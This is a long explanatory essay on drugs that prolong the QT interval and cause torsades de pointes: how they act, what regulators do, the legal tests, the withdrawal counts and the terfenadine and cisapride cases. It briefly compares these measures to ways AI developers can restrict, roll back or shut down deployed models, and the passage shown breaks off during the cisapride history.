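# Restrict or withdraw: what drugs that disturb heart rhythm can teach about AI systems with known dangerous failures

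## How some drugs disturb the heart's rhythm, and what regulators can do about it

Torsades de pointes (TdP) is a fast, twisting heart rhythm that can end by itself within seconds or cause sudden death. Some people inherit a tendency to it. Many other cases occur after someone takes a medicine, often one that isn't for the heart, such as an antibiotic, an antihistamine or an anti-nausea drug. Manufacturers and regulators have withdrawn about fourteen drugs because of TdP, but forty-nine drugs with the same known risk were still on sale in 2019 under warnings, dose limits and monitoring.

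Withdrawal ends a product's availability, whether the regulator or the maker decides on it. Restriction keeps the product available but limits who may use it, for what, how much or under what monitoring. Developers of AI systems face a similar choice when a system has a dangerous failure mode (a known way of going wrong) that most users never encounter. Drug regulators have made this choice many times for drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm, and the details of that harm explain much about how they choose.

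### From slow recovery to a twisting rhythm

The inside of a resting heart muscle cell is negatively charged. When the signal to beat arrives, positive ions rush in, the charge flips and the cell contracts. The cell must then restore its negative charge before it can beat properly again, and the drugs disturb this recovery. *QT interval prolongation* (Gotta and Donner, 2025) divides the recovery into three phases. First, a brief outflow of potassium lowers the voltage a little. The voltage then plateaus while calcium flowing in balances potassium flowing out. In the last phase, the potassium outflow exceeds the calcium inflow and brings the cell back to rest. Much of that final outflow passes through one type of pore in the cell's membrane, the hERG channel.

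An electrocardiogram (ECG) picks up the sum of these changes across the heart's main pumping chambers. The QT interval is the time on the trace from the start of electrical activation to the end of recovery. It shortens naturally when the heart beats faster, so doctors convert it to a value corrected for heart rate, the QTc. About 25 formulas exist for this. Two of the oldest divide the QT interval by a root of RR, the time between beats in seconds:

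- Bazett: QTc = QT / RR^(1/2)
- Fridericia: QTc = QT / RR^(1/3)

At 60 beats a minute, RR is 1 second, and both formulas leave the measured QT unchanged. At 100 beats a minute, RR is 0.6 seconds, and a measured QT of 400 milliseconds (ms) becomes about 516 ms by Bazett's formula and 474 ms by Fridericia's. The usual alarm threshold is 500 ms, so the choice of formula can determine whether a patient exceeds it. Normal corrected values are below 430 ms in men and 450 ms in women.

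Drugs lengthen the QT interval mostly by blocking the hERG channel, which is unusually easy to block. Kallergis, Goudis and colleagues, in *Mechanisms, Risk Factors, and Management of Acquired Long QT Syndrome* (2012), attribute this partly to the pore's structure. It has a large central cavity, and two amino acids that most other potassium channels lack point into it and give many compounds a place to bind. The drugs that block the channel are therefore varied. Cubeddu (2009), in *Iatrogenic QT Abnormalities and Fatal Arrhythmias*, lists the antibiotic erythromycin, the stomach drug cisapride and the antipsychotic haloperidol among the direct blockers. A few other drugs, such as arsenic trioxide, have much the same effect by keeping new channels from reaching the membrane instead of blocking the pore.

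With fewer working hERG channels, potassium leaves more slowly and the cell takes longer to recover. In most people nothing further happens. Sometimes, though, the delay lets positive charge flow back into the cell, largely through calcium channels, before recovery is complete. The voltage then rises a second time, which cardiologists call an early afterdepolarization. If this rise is large enough, it sets off an extra beat, which spreads into tissue where some regions have recovered and others have not. The electrical wave can then travel around the regions that are still recovering and return to excite the rest again, causing TdP. This last part is the least certain, and according to *Classifying Drugs by their Arrhythmogenic Risk Using Machine Learning*, it remains unclear how afterdepolarizations in cells turn into an arrhythmia of the whole heart.

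The effects of an episode depend on how long it lasts. CredibleMeds, a group whose lists of QT-prolonging drugs doctors often consult, gives rough timings in its page for clinicians, *Overview of Long QT Syndrome and Torsades de Pointes* (2010). An episode of a few seconds may cause dizziness or palpitations. After about ten seconds the patient collapses, sometimes with a seizure, because the heart is pumping too little blood to the brain. If a normal rhythm does not return within a minute or two, the patient dies. Doctors can stop a sustained episode with an electric shock. They also give magnesium into a vein and stop the drug.

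### Danger signs and risk factors

Doctors watch for a QTc of 500 ms or more, or a rise of more than 60 ms from the patient's baseline. CredibleMeds considers patients who reach either mark to be at extreme risk and calls for emergency correction. Risk begins below these marks. *Drug-induced torsades de pointes* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that each additional 10 ms raises the risk of TdP by about 5 to 7%, which compounds to an increase of between a third and a half over 60 ms. The review *QTc Interval Prolongation as an Adverse Event of Azole Antifungal Drugs* includes patients who developed TdP at a QTc of around 490 ms.

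The QTc can also overstate a drug's risk. Ranolazine, a heart drug, blocks the hERG channel and lengthens the QTc, yet it protects against arrhythmia, probably because it also blocks an inward sodium current that would otherwise help cause afterdepolarizations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the QTc as a useful but imperfect marker in its guidance to companies on what to tell prescribers, *QTc Information in Human Prescription Drug and Biological Product Labeling* (2025).

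Most people who get TdP from a non-cardiac drug have at least one other known risk factor. A common one is low potassium, which diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water) can cause. Low magnesium, low calcium and a slow pulse also raise the risk, as do old age, heart failure, a past heart attack and other heart disease. Women are more at risk than men. Their QTc is about 12 to 15 ms longer in young adulthood, probably because testosterone shortens the interval in men, so a drug doesn't have to lengthen it as much to make it dangerous.

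Other medicines can raise the risk of TdP in two ways. A second QT-prolonging drug adds its own effect. A drug that doesn't affect the heart may also slow the breakdown of one that does, so that a normal dose builds up to an unusually high concentration. Gotta and Donner attribute the TdP cases that ended the sale of cisapride and the antihistamine terfenadine to this second type of interaction, in patients taking normal doses.

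A doctor can check a patient's potassium, pulse, heart history and other medicines, so restrictions can be based on these. Other risk factors are hidden, such as gene variants that leave a person's ECG normal until a drug removes the last of the heart's spare capacity to recover after each beat. *Antiemetic-associated QT prolongation*, a September 2026 review of anti-nausea drugs, gives this as one reason why the same dose of a drug can be harmless to most patients and catastrophic for a few.

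### How rare it is, and how often it kills

Estimates of how often TdP occurs range from 3.2 to 160 cases per million people a year, according to Wu and colleagues. The highest figure comes from a Belgian hospital that treats complicated cases. About half of the events there involved acquired QT prolongation, mostly in patients taking at least one QT-prolonging drug. A study cited in *Metabolic and electrolyte abnormalities as risk factors in drug-induced long QT syndrome* counted only hospital admissions for drug-induced TdP and estimated about 40 per million a year. That is probably too low for the whole population, since cases outside hospital often go unreported.

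These are rates per person, but a regulator would rather know the rate per user of a particular drug. That rate can be high for drugs that treat heart rhythm. About 2.4% of patients on sotalol, one such drug, developed TdP. The rate for non-cardiac drugs is often below 1 in 10,000 users, even for those that later left the market.

About 10 to 20% of TdP cases are fatal. At 1 case per 10,000 users, one or two of every 100,000 people who take the drug would die from TdP. Few doctors would ever see such a death, but a drug with ten million users would kill 100 to 200 people.

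Wu and colleagues found 3,807 reports of TdP among 9.2 million reports of side effects submitted to the FDA between 2004 and late 2021. Women made up 57% of these cases and men 34%, with sex not recorded for the rest. A third of the patients were 65 or older. The reports can't show how often TdP occurs with each drug, because nobody knows how many people took it without trouble.

### What a regulator can do, from mildest to most severe

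The mildest measure is a warning in the label, the approved prescribing information. The FDA considers a warning justified when a drug clearly lengthens the QTc in studies, especially if its chemistry makes arrhythmia plausible, or when trials show more events such as fainting, seizures or sudden death. The agency wants the warning to include the share of patients whose QTc passed 500 ms or rose by more than 60 ms. It should also describe steps doctors can take to manage the risk, such as correcting low potassium before treatment.

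A contraindication goes further and rules the drug out for certain patients or combinations of drugs. US rules reserve it for cases where the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. The FDA therefore suggests contraindications for patients at high risk of QT prolongation, but generally advises against them for drugs that treat life-threatening illness, such as cancer. Two drugs that pose the same danger to the heart can thus be treated differently if their benefits differ. CredibleMeds illustrates this with two cases. In one, a patient in intensive care has a blood infection that only one QT-prolonging antibiotic can treat, and should get that antibiotic with close ECG monitoring. In the other, a patient who survived a cardiac arrest while taking such an antibiotic for mild bronchitis should get a different one, if any.

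The boxed warning is the most prominent warning a US drug label can carry. The FDA recommends one when there is reasonable evidence that a drug causes TdP, another life-threatening arrhythmia, or cardiac death with QT prolongation. It also recommends one for a drug that lengthens the QTc considerably, for example by more than 20 ms, if the intended patients are already prone to arrhythmia.

Regulators can also limit the dose. QT prolongation generally increases with the concentration of the drug in the blood, so a lower dose or a slower infusion can remove much of the risk while patients still get the treatment. These limits can be precise. For ondansetron, which prevents vomiting during chemotherapy, Gotta and Donner report a maximum intravenous dose of 16 mg for adults under 75 and 8 mg for older patients, who clear the drug more slowly, with both doses given over at least 15 minutes. Researchers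 derived these numbers from a model of concentration and QTc to keep the average prolongation to 10 ms or less.

Regulators can also require monitoring. A drug's label may call for an ECG before the first dose and at set intervals afterwards, with instructions to pause the drug if the QTc passes a stated limit and to stop it permanently if TdP occurs. Patients given sotalol have had to stay in hospital for heart monitoring, though better modelling of intravenous doses has since allowed doctors to shorten the stay. This monitoring is expensive and much easier to justify for a drug that treats a dangerous heart condition than for one that treats heartburn.

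All the measures so far depend on a doctor or pharmacist reading the label and acting on it. Under restricted distribution, the maker instead supplies the drug only to patients or prescribers who meet set conditions. Cubeddu describes how cisapride, which doctors had prescribed widely for heartburn, ended up in a limited-access programme of this type.

Beyond this point, the drug is no longer generally available. A suspension temporarily removes permission to sell it while the authority examines the evidence or the company fixes the problem. A withdrawal is meant to be permanent.

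### The legal tests

In the United States, the FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug on either of two safety grounds, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of federal regulations. The first is that experience or scientific data show the drug to be "unsafe for use under the conditions of use" on which the agency based its approval. The second is that new evidence, taken together with the old, reveals that the drug is "not shown to be safe" under those conditions. The second requires less, because the FDA only has to show that the evidence no longer establishes the drug's safety, not that the drug is harmful.

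Both grounds refer to the approved conditions of use. When the FDA lowers a maximum dose or adds a contraindication, it changes those conditions, so a drug that was unsafe under the old label may be safe under the new one. This is a good reason to try restriction before withdrawal, provided that doctors follow the new label.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in the text of the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717, Approved June 25, 1938 (52 Stat. 1040)* (1938), also lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services suspend an approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The company then gets prompt notice and a fast hearing. The Secretary may not delegate this power, so only a cabinet member, or whoever is acting in that post, can suspend an approval before a hearing.

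European law explicitly includes benefit in the test. Under Article 116 of the EU's medicines code, *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the authorities "shall suspend, revoke or vary" a marketing authorisation if they consider the product harmful or ineffective, if its composition differs from the declared one, or if its balance of risk and benefit is not favourable. Varying an authorisation means changing its terms, for instance by adding a contraindication. The authorities must act, but they can choose among the three actions, so the same finding can lead to a restriction or to the end of the authorisation. Article 117 also requires member states to prohibit supply and take the product off the market on grounds that again include harm, lack of effect and an unfavourable balance.

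The EU has just rewritten this code. According to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, the new directive and regulation enter into force on 23 December 2026. Most of their provisions will not apply until December 2028, so the 2001 tests still apply for now.

### The matching measures for an AI system

Developers who run an AI model on their own servers have a similar range of measures, and *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list. A usage policy can forbid high-stakes applications, much as a contraindication rules out certain patients. Rate limits, the closest equivalent to a dose limit, cap how many requests a user may send. Feature limits switch off particular abilities, such as the use of outside tools, or filter dangerous outputs. The developer can also reserve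 a model for vetted users, as in restricted distribution. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the technology company G42's commitment to give only trusted users with verified credentials access to high-risk models. More severe steps are a full shutdown or a rollback to an earlier version, which O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend preparing in advance for customers who cannot do without the service. Later lists include similar measures. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) includes release in stages, rollback and emergency shutdown, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) covers rate limits, suspending a customer, retiring a version and closing a whole platform. Ansari finds that the basic technology for fifteen of twenty such mechanisms, including those for monitoring and verification, is already in commercial use. These measures work only while the developer controls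 the model. Once a company has published a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, anyone can run or alter a copy, and the company can no longer limit its use or shut it down.

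## Where the figures fourteen and forty-nine come from

A group of scientists, most of them at the FDA, counted fourteen drugs that had left the market because of TdP. CredibleMeds counted forty-nine drugs on sale in October 2019 that clearly cause it. The two groups counted differently, so adding their figures doesn't show that regulators withdraw 14 in every 63 such drugs, or 22%.

### The fourteen withdrawn drugs

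Johannesen, Vicente and colleagues (2014) report in *Improving the Assessment of Heart Toxicity for All New Drugs* that fourteen drugs had been removed worldwide because of TdP. They gave the count only as background to their work on using the ECG to tell dangerous hERG blockers from fairly harmless ones, and their abstract doesn't name the drugs.

A year earlier, *Dealing with Global Safety Issues* (Stockbridge, Morganroth and colleagues, 2013) had included a table of fourteen drugs withdrawn because they could prolong the QT interval or cause TdP. This table is very probably the source of the figure, because the number matches and Norman Stockbridge and Christine Garnett, both at the FDA, worked on both papers. That evidence doesn't confirm any single drug as one of the fourteen that Johannesen and colleagues had in mind.

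The table extends an earlier count by Rashmi Shah, a consultant who also worked on the 2013 paper. Shah found that 38 drugs left the market worldwide between 1990 and March 2006, ten of them (26%) because of QT prolongation or TdP. Only liver damage led to more withdrawals, with fourteen, which matches the table's total by coincidence. Of the fourteen withdrawals in the table, ten fall within Shah's period, two came earlier and two came later.

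The table below lists these drugs with the years given by Stockbridge and colleagues. The places and a second set of years come from *List of medicinal products withdrawn because of adverse drug reactions*, a much longer table that covers withdrawals for every kind of side effect. Neither source lists substitutes, so the last column is a rough guide based on ordinary medical practice.

| Drug | Use | Year in Stockbridge and colleagues | First withdrawal and places in the longer list | Possible substitute |
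|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prenylamine | Angina | 1988 | 1989, worldwide | Beta-blockers, nitrates |
| Lidoflazine | Angina | 1989 | Not listed | Beta-blockers, nitrates |
| Terodiline | Urinary incontinence | 1991 | 1991, worldwide | Oxybutynin |
| Terfenadine | Hay fever | 1998 | 1997, US, Canada and 11 other countries | Fexofenadine, loratadine |
| Sertindole | Psychosis | 1998 | 1998, UK, Bulgaria, Spain | Risperidone, olanzapine |
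| Astemizole | Hay fever | 1999 | 1987, 17 countries including the US | Loratadine, cetirizine |
| Grepafloxacin | Bacterial infection | 1999 | 1999, worldwide | Ciprofloxacin |
| Cisapride | Acid reflux | 2000 | 2000, 18 countries including the US, UK and Germany | Omeprazole |
| Droperidol | Agitation, psychosis | 2001 | 2001, UK, Indonesia | Haloperidol |
| Levacetylmethadol | Opioid dependence | 2001 | 2001, Europe, US | Methadone |
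| Dofetilide | Atrial fibrillation | 2004 | 2004, Europe | Sotalol, amiodarone |
| Thioridazine | Psychosis | 2005 | 2000, worldwide | Olanzapine |
| Clobutinol | Cough | 2007 | 2007, Europe, Argentina | Dextromethorphan |
| Dextropropoxyphene | Pain | 2009 | 2007, Europe, US, India and others (combined with paracetamol) | Paracetamol, codeine |

The two sources give different withdrawal years for five of the thirteen drugs they share. The years for astemizole differ by twelve because the longer list records the first withdrawal in any country, and other countries kept selling the drug into the late 1990s.

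Four of the fourteen drugs may not belong in the count. Stockbridge and colleagues mark dofetilide and lidoflazine as never commercialised, although they also write that lidoflazine left the UK and other European markets in 1989. Sertindole later returned to sale. Dextropropoxyphene was also dangerous in overdose, so its effect on the QT interval was only part of the case against it. Excluding all four would leave ten.

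A looser count would be higher. The longer list includes probucol, a cholesterol drug withdrawn in Germany, France and the US from 1989 with TdP as the stated reason, and sparfloxacin, an antibiotic withdrawn for QT prolongation and for making skin sensitive to light. A third candidate is bepridil, which left the US market in 2004 for "cardiovascular" reasons. Stockbridge and colleagues name it among the drugs known to cause TdP but don't include it in their table. Adding these three gives seventeen, and there may be more, because the longer list often gives the reason only as "cardiovascular".

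Earlier counts also varied. By 2004 the pharmacologist Dan Roden had counted nine drugs that regulators or makers had removed or severely restricted. Stockbridge and colleagues list eleven withdrawals up to the end of that year, even though their table is meant to exclude drugs that were only restricted.

Even within one country, the total depends on which official notices one reads. FDA Law Blog's *How Often Are Drugs Withdrawn for Safety or Effectiveness Reasons* (2015) found eleven FDA determinations that a company had stopped selling a product for reasons of safety or effectiveness. They included astemizole but not terfenadine, the better-known case. The FDA had dealt with terfenadine in another type of notice, which withdraws the approval itself. It had issued about 250 of those since 1994, for human and animal drugs together.

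Sources also disagree on whether the withdrawals stopped in 2005, when regulators in the US, Europe and Japan began to adopt common guidelines for QT testing. *Rechanneling the cardiac proarrhythmia safety paradigm* (Sager, Gintant and colleagues, 2014) states that no marketed drug had been withdrawn over TdP since then. Stockbridge also co-wrote that paper, but his own table from the year before lists clobutinol as withdrawn in 2007 and dextropropoxyphene in 2009. FDA's *Finding a Better Test for Predicting the Risk Drugs Pose* makes the narrower and more defensible claim that no *new* drug has left the market over arrhythmia since the test became mandatory. Clobutinol and dextropropoxyphene both date from the 1960s and reached the market without the test.

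### The forty-nine retained drugs

The other figure comes from Healio's *Drug labels, QT prolongation and ECG recommendations*, an October 2019 article co-written by the head of the non-profit behind CredibleMeds. The article reported 49 drugs on the market in the known-risk category, 128 in the possible-risk category and 50 in the conditional-risk category.

CredibleMeds assigns a drug to one of these after weighing sixteen types of evidence from four sources: the medical literature, official drug labels, the FDA's database of side-effect reports and a similar World Health Organization database. A review can start when a new drug's label mentions QT prolongation, when a doctor emails a case report, or when staff find something in their monthly search of new articles, which turns up about 80 to 150 papers. The reviewers then ask the standard questions for telling cause from coincidence, such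 as whether the effect grows with the dose, whether it began after the patient took the drug, and whether the drug blocks the hERG channel.

CredibleMeds' *Risk Categories for Drugs that Prolong QT and induce Torsades de Pointes* defines the categories as follows:

- Known risk: the drug prolongs the QT interval and is clearly associated with TdP, even when patients take it as recommended.
- Possible risk: the drug can prolong the QT interval, but evidence that it causes TdP when taken as recommended is lacking.
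- Conditional risk: the drug is associated with TdP only in certain circumstances, such as an overdose, low potassium or a combination with another drug, or it helps to create those circumstances.

For the known-risk category, reviewers need evidence of both QT prolongation and TdP. The evidence of TdP can be published cases or a statistical signal in one of the two databases. To find a signal, software compares the number of reports linking the drug to TdP with the number expected by chance. CredibleMeds counts the result only if the whole 90% credible interval for the ratio (the range that probably contains the true value) is at or above 2, or twice the expected number.

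Combinations of drugs get a further test, which divides one cautious estimate by another:

Interaction score = (lower bound for the two drugs and TdP together) / (highest upper bound for any pair among them)

A score above 1 means that the two drugs together are more strongly linked to TdP than any pair among the three, such as one drug and TdP, could explain. This matters mostly for the conditional-risk category.

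The review team must agree unanimously before it recommends a change, and any member of an advisory board of nearly forty outside experts can ask for a decision to be reconsidered. The evidence for including each of the forty-nine drugs is therefore fairly strong. But the category doesn't show how large a drug's risk is, and CredibleMeds advises against using its lists to rank drugs by toxicity.

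Differences within the category can be large. *Detection of Clinically Significant Drug-Drug Interactions in Fatal Torsades de Pointes* (2025) analyzed 4,313 cases reported to the FDA and calculated reporting odds ratios, which compare the odds that a report about one drug concerns TdP with the same odds for all other drugs. The ratio was about 54 for methadone and 255 for sotalol, both known-risk drugs. These ratios aren't risks per patient, but a nearly fivefold gap is a good reason not to treat the forty-nine as equally dangerous.

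The drugs also carry different restrictions. According to Healio, the labels of 95 drugs across the three categories recommend some ECG monitoring of the QT interval, but only 22 call for a check before the first prescription. Each of 77 drugs had at least one other medicine that doctors were told never to combine with it.

Forty-nine is best read as the count for October 2019, and the number has probably changed since then. CredibleMeds revises its lists often, most recently in April 2026, but it announces individual changes without giving new totals. Several recent additions, including two newly marketed cancer drugs, went into the possible-risk category.

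### Why 14 in 63 is not a withdrawal rate

The two counts don't give a withdrawal rate, because they don't describe a single group of drugs followed over time. Calculating a rate would mean taking every drug found to cause TdP while on sale in a given territory, then counting how many the regulator withdrew.

One difference between the two counts is the dates they cover. The withdrawals run from 1988 to 2009, and many followed a surge of reports. Of 2,194 cases of QT prolongation or TdP in the FDA's database from 1969 to 1998, 93% dated from the last ten years of that period. The forty-nine are the drugs on sale at one moment a decade after the last withdrawal in the table. A known-risk drug that its maker had dropped by then because of poor sales would appear in neither count.

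A bigger problem is that a drug can be in the table of withdrawals because a few countries withdrew it and also count as "on the market" because it is still sold elsewhere. Droperidol was withdrawn in the UK and Indonesia in 2001, but *Perioperative Arrhythmias*, a 2026 review of heart rhythm problems around surgery, lists it among the drugs doctors still use for nausea and agitation. The review puts droperidol and the related drug haloperidol under known or conditional risk. Each drug in both counts reduces the true total below 63.

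The evidence required also differs. CredibleMeds requires cases of TdP, or a signal of them, from patients who took the drug as recommended. Stockbridge and colleagues also included drugs withdrawn for their potential to prolong the QT interval, which is a lower bar. A drug in the known-risk category may no longer be on sale. The 2025 analysis of FDA reports still lists cisapride as known risk, many years after most patients lost access to it.

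Shah's figure of 10 in 38 does have a proper denominator, but it is the share of withdrawn drugs that were withdrawn because of their effect on the QT interval. None of these counts gives the share of TdP-causing drugs that regulators withdraw, which could be much higher or lower. The counts do show that both outcomes were common, so a known link with TdP has never been enough by itself to end a drug's sale.

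### The same drug in Europe and the United States

Counting is difficult partly because regulators reached different decisions about the same drug. Stockbridge and colleagues note that European and American authorities frequently differ over approvals as well as withdrawals. They attribute this to differences in local culture, experience of the hazard, the doses and combinations that doctors prescribe, and the alternatives available.

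Prenylamine, lidoflazine and terodiline never had US approval, so the FDA had nothing to withdraw. After the UK approved sertindole and the antihistamine mizolastine in 1995 and 1996, other EU members weighed the benefits and risks quite differently, although neither drug had caused TdP in trials. Sertindole, the only one of the two among the fourteen, lengthened the QT interval by more than 20 ms, while mizolastine's effect was modest.

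Cisapride shows how much the approved dose can matter. The maximum was 80 mg a day in the US and 40 mg in Europe, and the rate of reported arrhythmias was about ten times higher in the US. US doctors may also have been more likely to report cases, so the dose may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the two regulators were judging the same molecule under different conditions of use.

The withdrawal of cisapride was also incomplete. According to Cubeddu, a limited-access programme remained in 2009 for patients who had a normal ECG and for whom other treatments had failed, and a specialist had to be consulted. Cisapride was therefore withdrawn for most patients but only restricted for the few who qualified, so anyone counting drugs has to classify it as one or the other.

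It is unclear when levacetylmethadol, an opioid for treating dependence on other opioids, left the US market. Stockbridge and colleagues cite it as a case where the EU and US differed over withdrawal, and their table gives 2001. The longer list shows it as withdrawn in both Europe and the US from 2001, but a separate entry shows alphacetylmethadol as withdrawn in the US in 2003. Levacetylmethadol is one of the two mirror-image forms of alphacetylmethadol, so the entries may describe a single drug that was withdrawn in Europe in 2001 and in the US about two years later.

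Dofetilide, the oddest of the fourteen, had its European authorisation end in 2004, but no company had ever sold it there, so no European patient lost a treatment. American doctors kept prescribing it for atrial fibrillation under strict conditions, including a label that in 2019 ruled out taking it with 21 other drugs. Counting dofetilide as a withdrawal is legally correct, but we can learn little from that withdrawal about how a regulator treats a dangerous drug that patients already depend on.

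### What the withdrawn and retained drugs treat

A common explanation is that regulators withdraw drugs that treat minor complaints and keep those that treat serious disease. In 2001, Canada's regulator came close to making this a rule for new drugs. Under its draft guidance, a drug that prolongs the QT interval at normal doses should not be a candidate for approval unless it treats a serious disease, treats a disease for which safer drugs don't work, or helps patients who can't use the alternatives.

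The explanation fits five of the fourteen: the two hay fever drugs, clobutinol for coughs, cisapride for reflux and terodiline for incontinence. It also fits many of the retained drugs, which include treatments for cancer, invasive fungal infections and dangerous heart rhythms. Quinidine, a heart drug, stayed on sale for decades after doctors linked it to fainting and sudden death. At a 1993 meeting of regulators, academics and companies in Philadelphia, some participants were surprised that it was still on the market.

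But at least six of the fourteen treated angina, psychosis, atrial fibrillation or opioid dependence, none of which is a minor complaint. Some of the retained drugs also have everyday uses. Azithromycin, which is in the known-risk category, is one of the most commonly prescribed antibiotics, and doctors routinely give ondansetron for nausea after surgery.

Some drugs have also left the market while others for the same condition stayed. Grepafloxacin is gone, but moxifloxacin, an antibiotic of the same class, remains, although *Perioperative Arrhythmias* recommends avoiding it in high-risk patients and choosing ciprofloxacin if they need a drug of this class. Thioridazine left the market but haloperidol stayed, and levacetylmethadol left but methadone stayed, despite methadone's own known risk of TdP. Both drugs in each pair treat the same condition, so the seriousness of the disease can't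 explain why regulators or makers gave up one and kept the other. The explanation must lie in how much each drug adds to the alternatives, how dangerous it is, and how well doctors can control the danger.

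## The case for withdrawal

Defenders of the withdrawals argue that a drug with a known risk of TdP should leave the market when it gives patients little that a safer treatment can't, and when years of warnings have failed to stop the deaths. In *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*, Curigliano, Spitaleri and colleagues (2009) warn against judging cancer drugs by rules that grew out of milder illnesses. Yet they agree that it makes sense to reject even a very small risk of TdP from a drug like terfenadine or cisapride. Those two drugs are a good test of the argument because the FDA and the makers tried milder measures for years before withdrawal.

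### From heart drugs to everyday medicines

Before 1958, quinidine was the only drug known to cause QT prolongation and fainting. Over the next two decades, doctors found the same effect in a growing number of drugs, most of them for psychiatric illness. By the late 1970s they had also reported TdP in patients taking prenylamine for angina, the chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart. Prenylamine was withdrawn from the UK and other European markets in 1988, the first of the fourteen drugs to go. Angina is a serious condition, but most patients could take an ordinary beta-blocker or a nitrate instead, so they probably lost little.

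From the late 1980s, TdP also appeared in people taking drugs for much less serious conditions. Terodiline, a drug for urinary incontinence, was withdrawn from European markets in 1991. Many doctors reported cases only after they had heard of the link, so the drug had been harming patients for some time before anyone saw the pattern. The antibiotic grepafloxacin was withdrawn in 1999. Infections can be dangerous, but doctors had many other antibiotics.

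The FDA's database held about 13 reports of QT prolongation or TdP from 1969 to 1978, 145 from the next ten years and 2,036 from the ten after that. About 61% involved a hospital stay and 10% ended in death. Some of the increase reflects greater awareness, since doctors report more once they know what to look for. But regulators hear of only about 10 to 20% of side effects, so the true number of cases was probably much higher in all three decades.

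### Terfenadine

The FDA approved terfenadine, sold as Seldane, in May 1985 for hay fever symptoms. It was the first antihistamine on the US market that caused no more drowsiness than a placebo in trials, a safety advantage for drivers. In autumn 1989, doctors at the National Naval Medical Center in Bethesda, Maryland, described the first recognised case of TdP in a patient taking it.

The cause was terfenadine's unusual dependence on an enzyme called CYP3A4, which converts almost all of a swallowed dose into fexofenadine before it reaches the general circulation. Fexofenadine relieves hay fever and has no effect on the heart's potassium channels. Unconverted terfenadine blocks them, but a healthy person who takes the recommended dose and no other medicine has very little of it in the blood.

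Several common drugs inhibit CYP3A4, including the antifungals ketoconazole and itraconazole and the antibiotics erythromycin and clarithromycin. Liver disease, such as alcoholic cirrhosis, can also impair the conversion of terfenadine to fexofenadine. In either case terfenadine builds up in the blood, and the patient gains almost nothing from it, because almost all of the benefit comes from fexofenadine.

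Letters to health professionals warned of terfenadine's danger in 1990, 1992 and 1996, and from 1992 the label carried a boxed warning against the risky combinations. The FDA proposed to end the drug's approval in *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1997). It accepted that the warnings had greatly reduced dangerous prescribing, but three studies from 1996 had found that some doctors still prescribed the combinations and some pharmacists still dispensed them. One of the studies also found that the software pharmacists used to detect interactions missed some of them.

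The FDA also argued that some patients would be in danger even if every doctor and pharmacist followed the label perfectly. People take hay fever tablets when they have symptoms and keep the rest. A patient might get terfenadine in the autumn and take a leftover tablet in the spring while on an antibiotic from a different doctor. By then the patient may well have forgotten the warning, and no professional would be there to repeat it. The list of drugs known to inhibit the enzyme was also growing, and many of them treated chronic conditions.

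The FDA did not end terfenadine's approval when the warnings failed. It considered the drug acceptably safe until July 1996, although loratadine, which also caused no extra drowsiness, had been available since 1993. The agency reasoned that some patients might do better on terfenadine than on loratadine, or might be allergic to the alternatives.

That reasoning no longer worked once the FDA approved fexofenadine on 25 July 1996. Terfenadine works by turning into fexofenadine in the body, so any patient who benefited from terfenadine would also benefit from fexofenadine. New side effects were also unlikely, since everyone who had taken terfenadine had in effect been taking fexofenadine. Fexofenadine had not lengthened the QT interval, even at doses well above the recommended one. After nearly five months of US sales, the FDA had received no reports of serious arrhythmia with fexofenadine.

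In January 1997 the FDA therefore proposed withdrawing terfenadine on the less demanding of its two legal grounds, that the drug was no longer "shown to be safe". Its benefit over the best alternative had fallen from modest to almost nothing, so even a small risk of death was too much. The drug was no more dangerous than before, and the warnings had probably made it safer. The agency applied the same logic to Seldane-D, which combined terfenadine with a decongestant. No such combination with fexofenadine existed yet, but the FDA considered taking two separate medicines a minor inconvenience compared with the risk to the heart.

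Many people still depended on the drug. Pharmacists had filled 6.5 million prescriptions for Seldane products in the first eleven months of 1996, according to The Spokesman-Review. Hoechst Marion Roussel, which made both Seldane and the new fexofenadine drug, Allegra, asked for a hearing, as did the maker of a generic version. In December 1997 the FDA approved Allegra-D, the missing combination with a decongestant, and Hoechst announced that it would take Seldane and Seldane-D off the market. The timing suggests that Hoechst was readier to give up the old products once it could replace both of them. Hoechst and the generic maker dropped their hearing requests the following summer. The approvals ended on 4 November 1998, almost 22 months after the proposal, according to the agency's final notice, *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1998).

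The decision also worried some in the industry. BioCentury's *Implications of FDA's Seldane decision* (1997) reported questions about what the FDA would do whenever a company won approval for a safer version of an existing drug. If each new version forced out the old one, patients could lose cheaper or better-tested medicines. But terfenadine is a narrow precedent, because the FDA had kept it on sale alongside an ordinary competitor for three years and acted only when the substitute was the substance that made terfenadine work.

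### Cisapride

Cisapride was a harder case because it had no such perfect substitute. It speeds the movement of food and acid through the digestive tract, whereas most heartburn drugs reduce acid. The FDA approved it in 1993 for adults with severe night-time heartburn that other treatments had not controlled. Doctors also prescribed it for conditions such as gastroparesis, in which the stomach empties too slowly.

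CYP3A4 also breaks down cisapride, so many of the drugs that made terfenadine dangerous made cisapride dangerous too. But cisapride itself both stimulates the gut and blocks the hERG channel, so its maker, Janssen Pharmaceutica, couldn't keep the benefit and remove the danger by selling the breakdown product instead.

The FDA received a growing number of reports of QT prolongation, TdP and other serious arrhythmias in patients taking the drug:

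| Date | Reports so far | Measures taken around that time |
|---|---|---|
| January 1995 | 12 | The first of several label changes, in 1995 |
| April 1996 | 34 | |
| June 1997 | 131 | |
| May 1998 | 273 | A stronger warning, in June 1998 |
| September 1999 | 288 | A letter to doctors, in June 1999 |
| January 2000 | 341 | A recommendation to do an ECG and blood tests before treatment |

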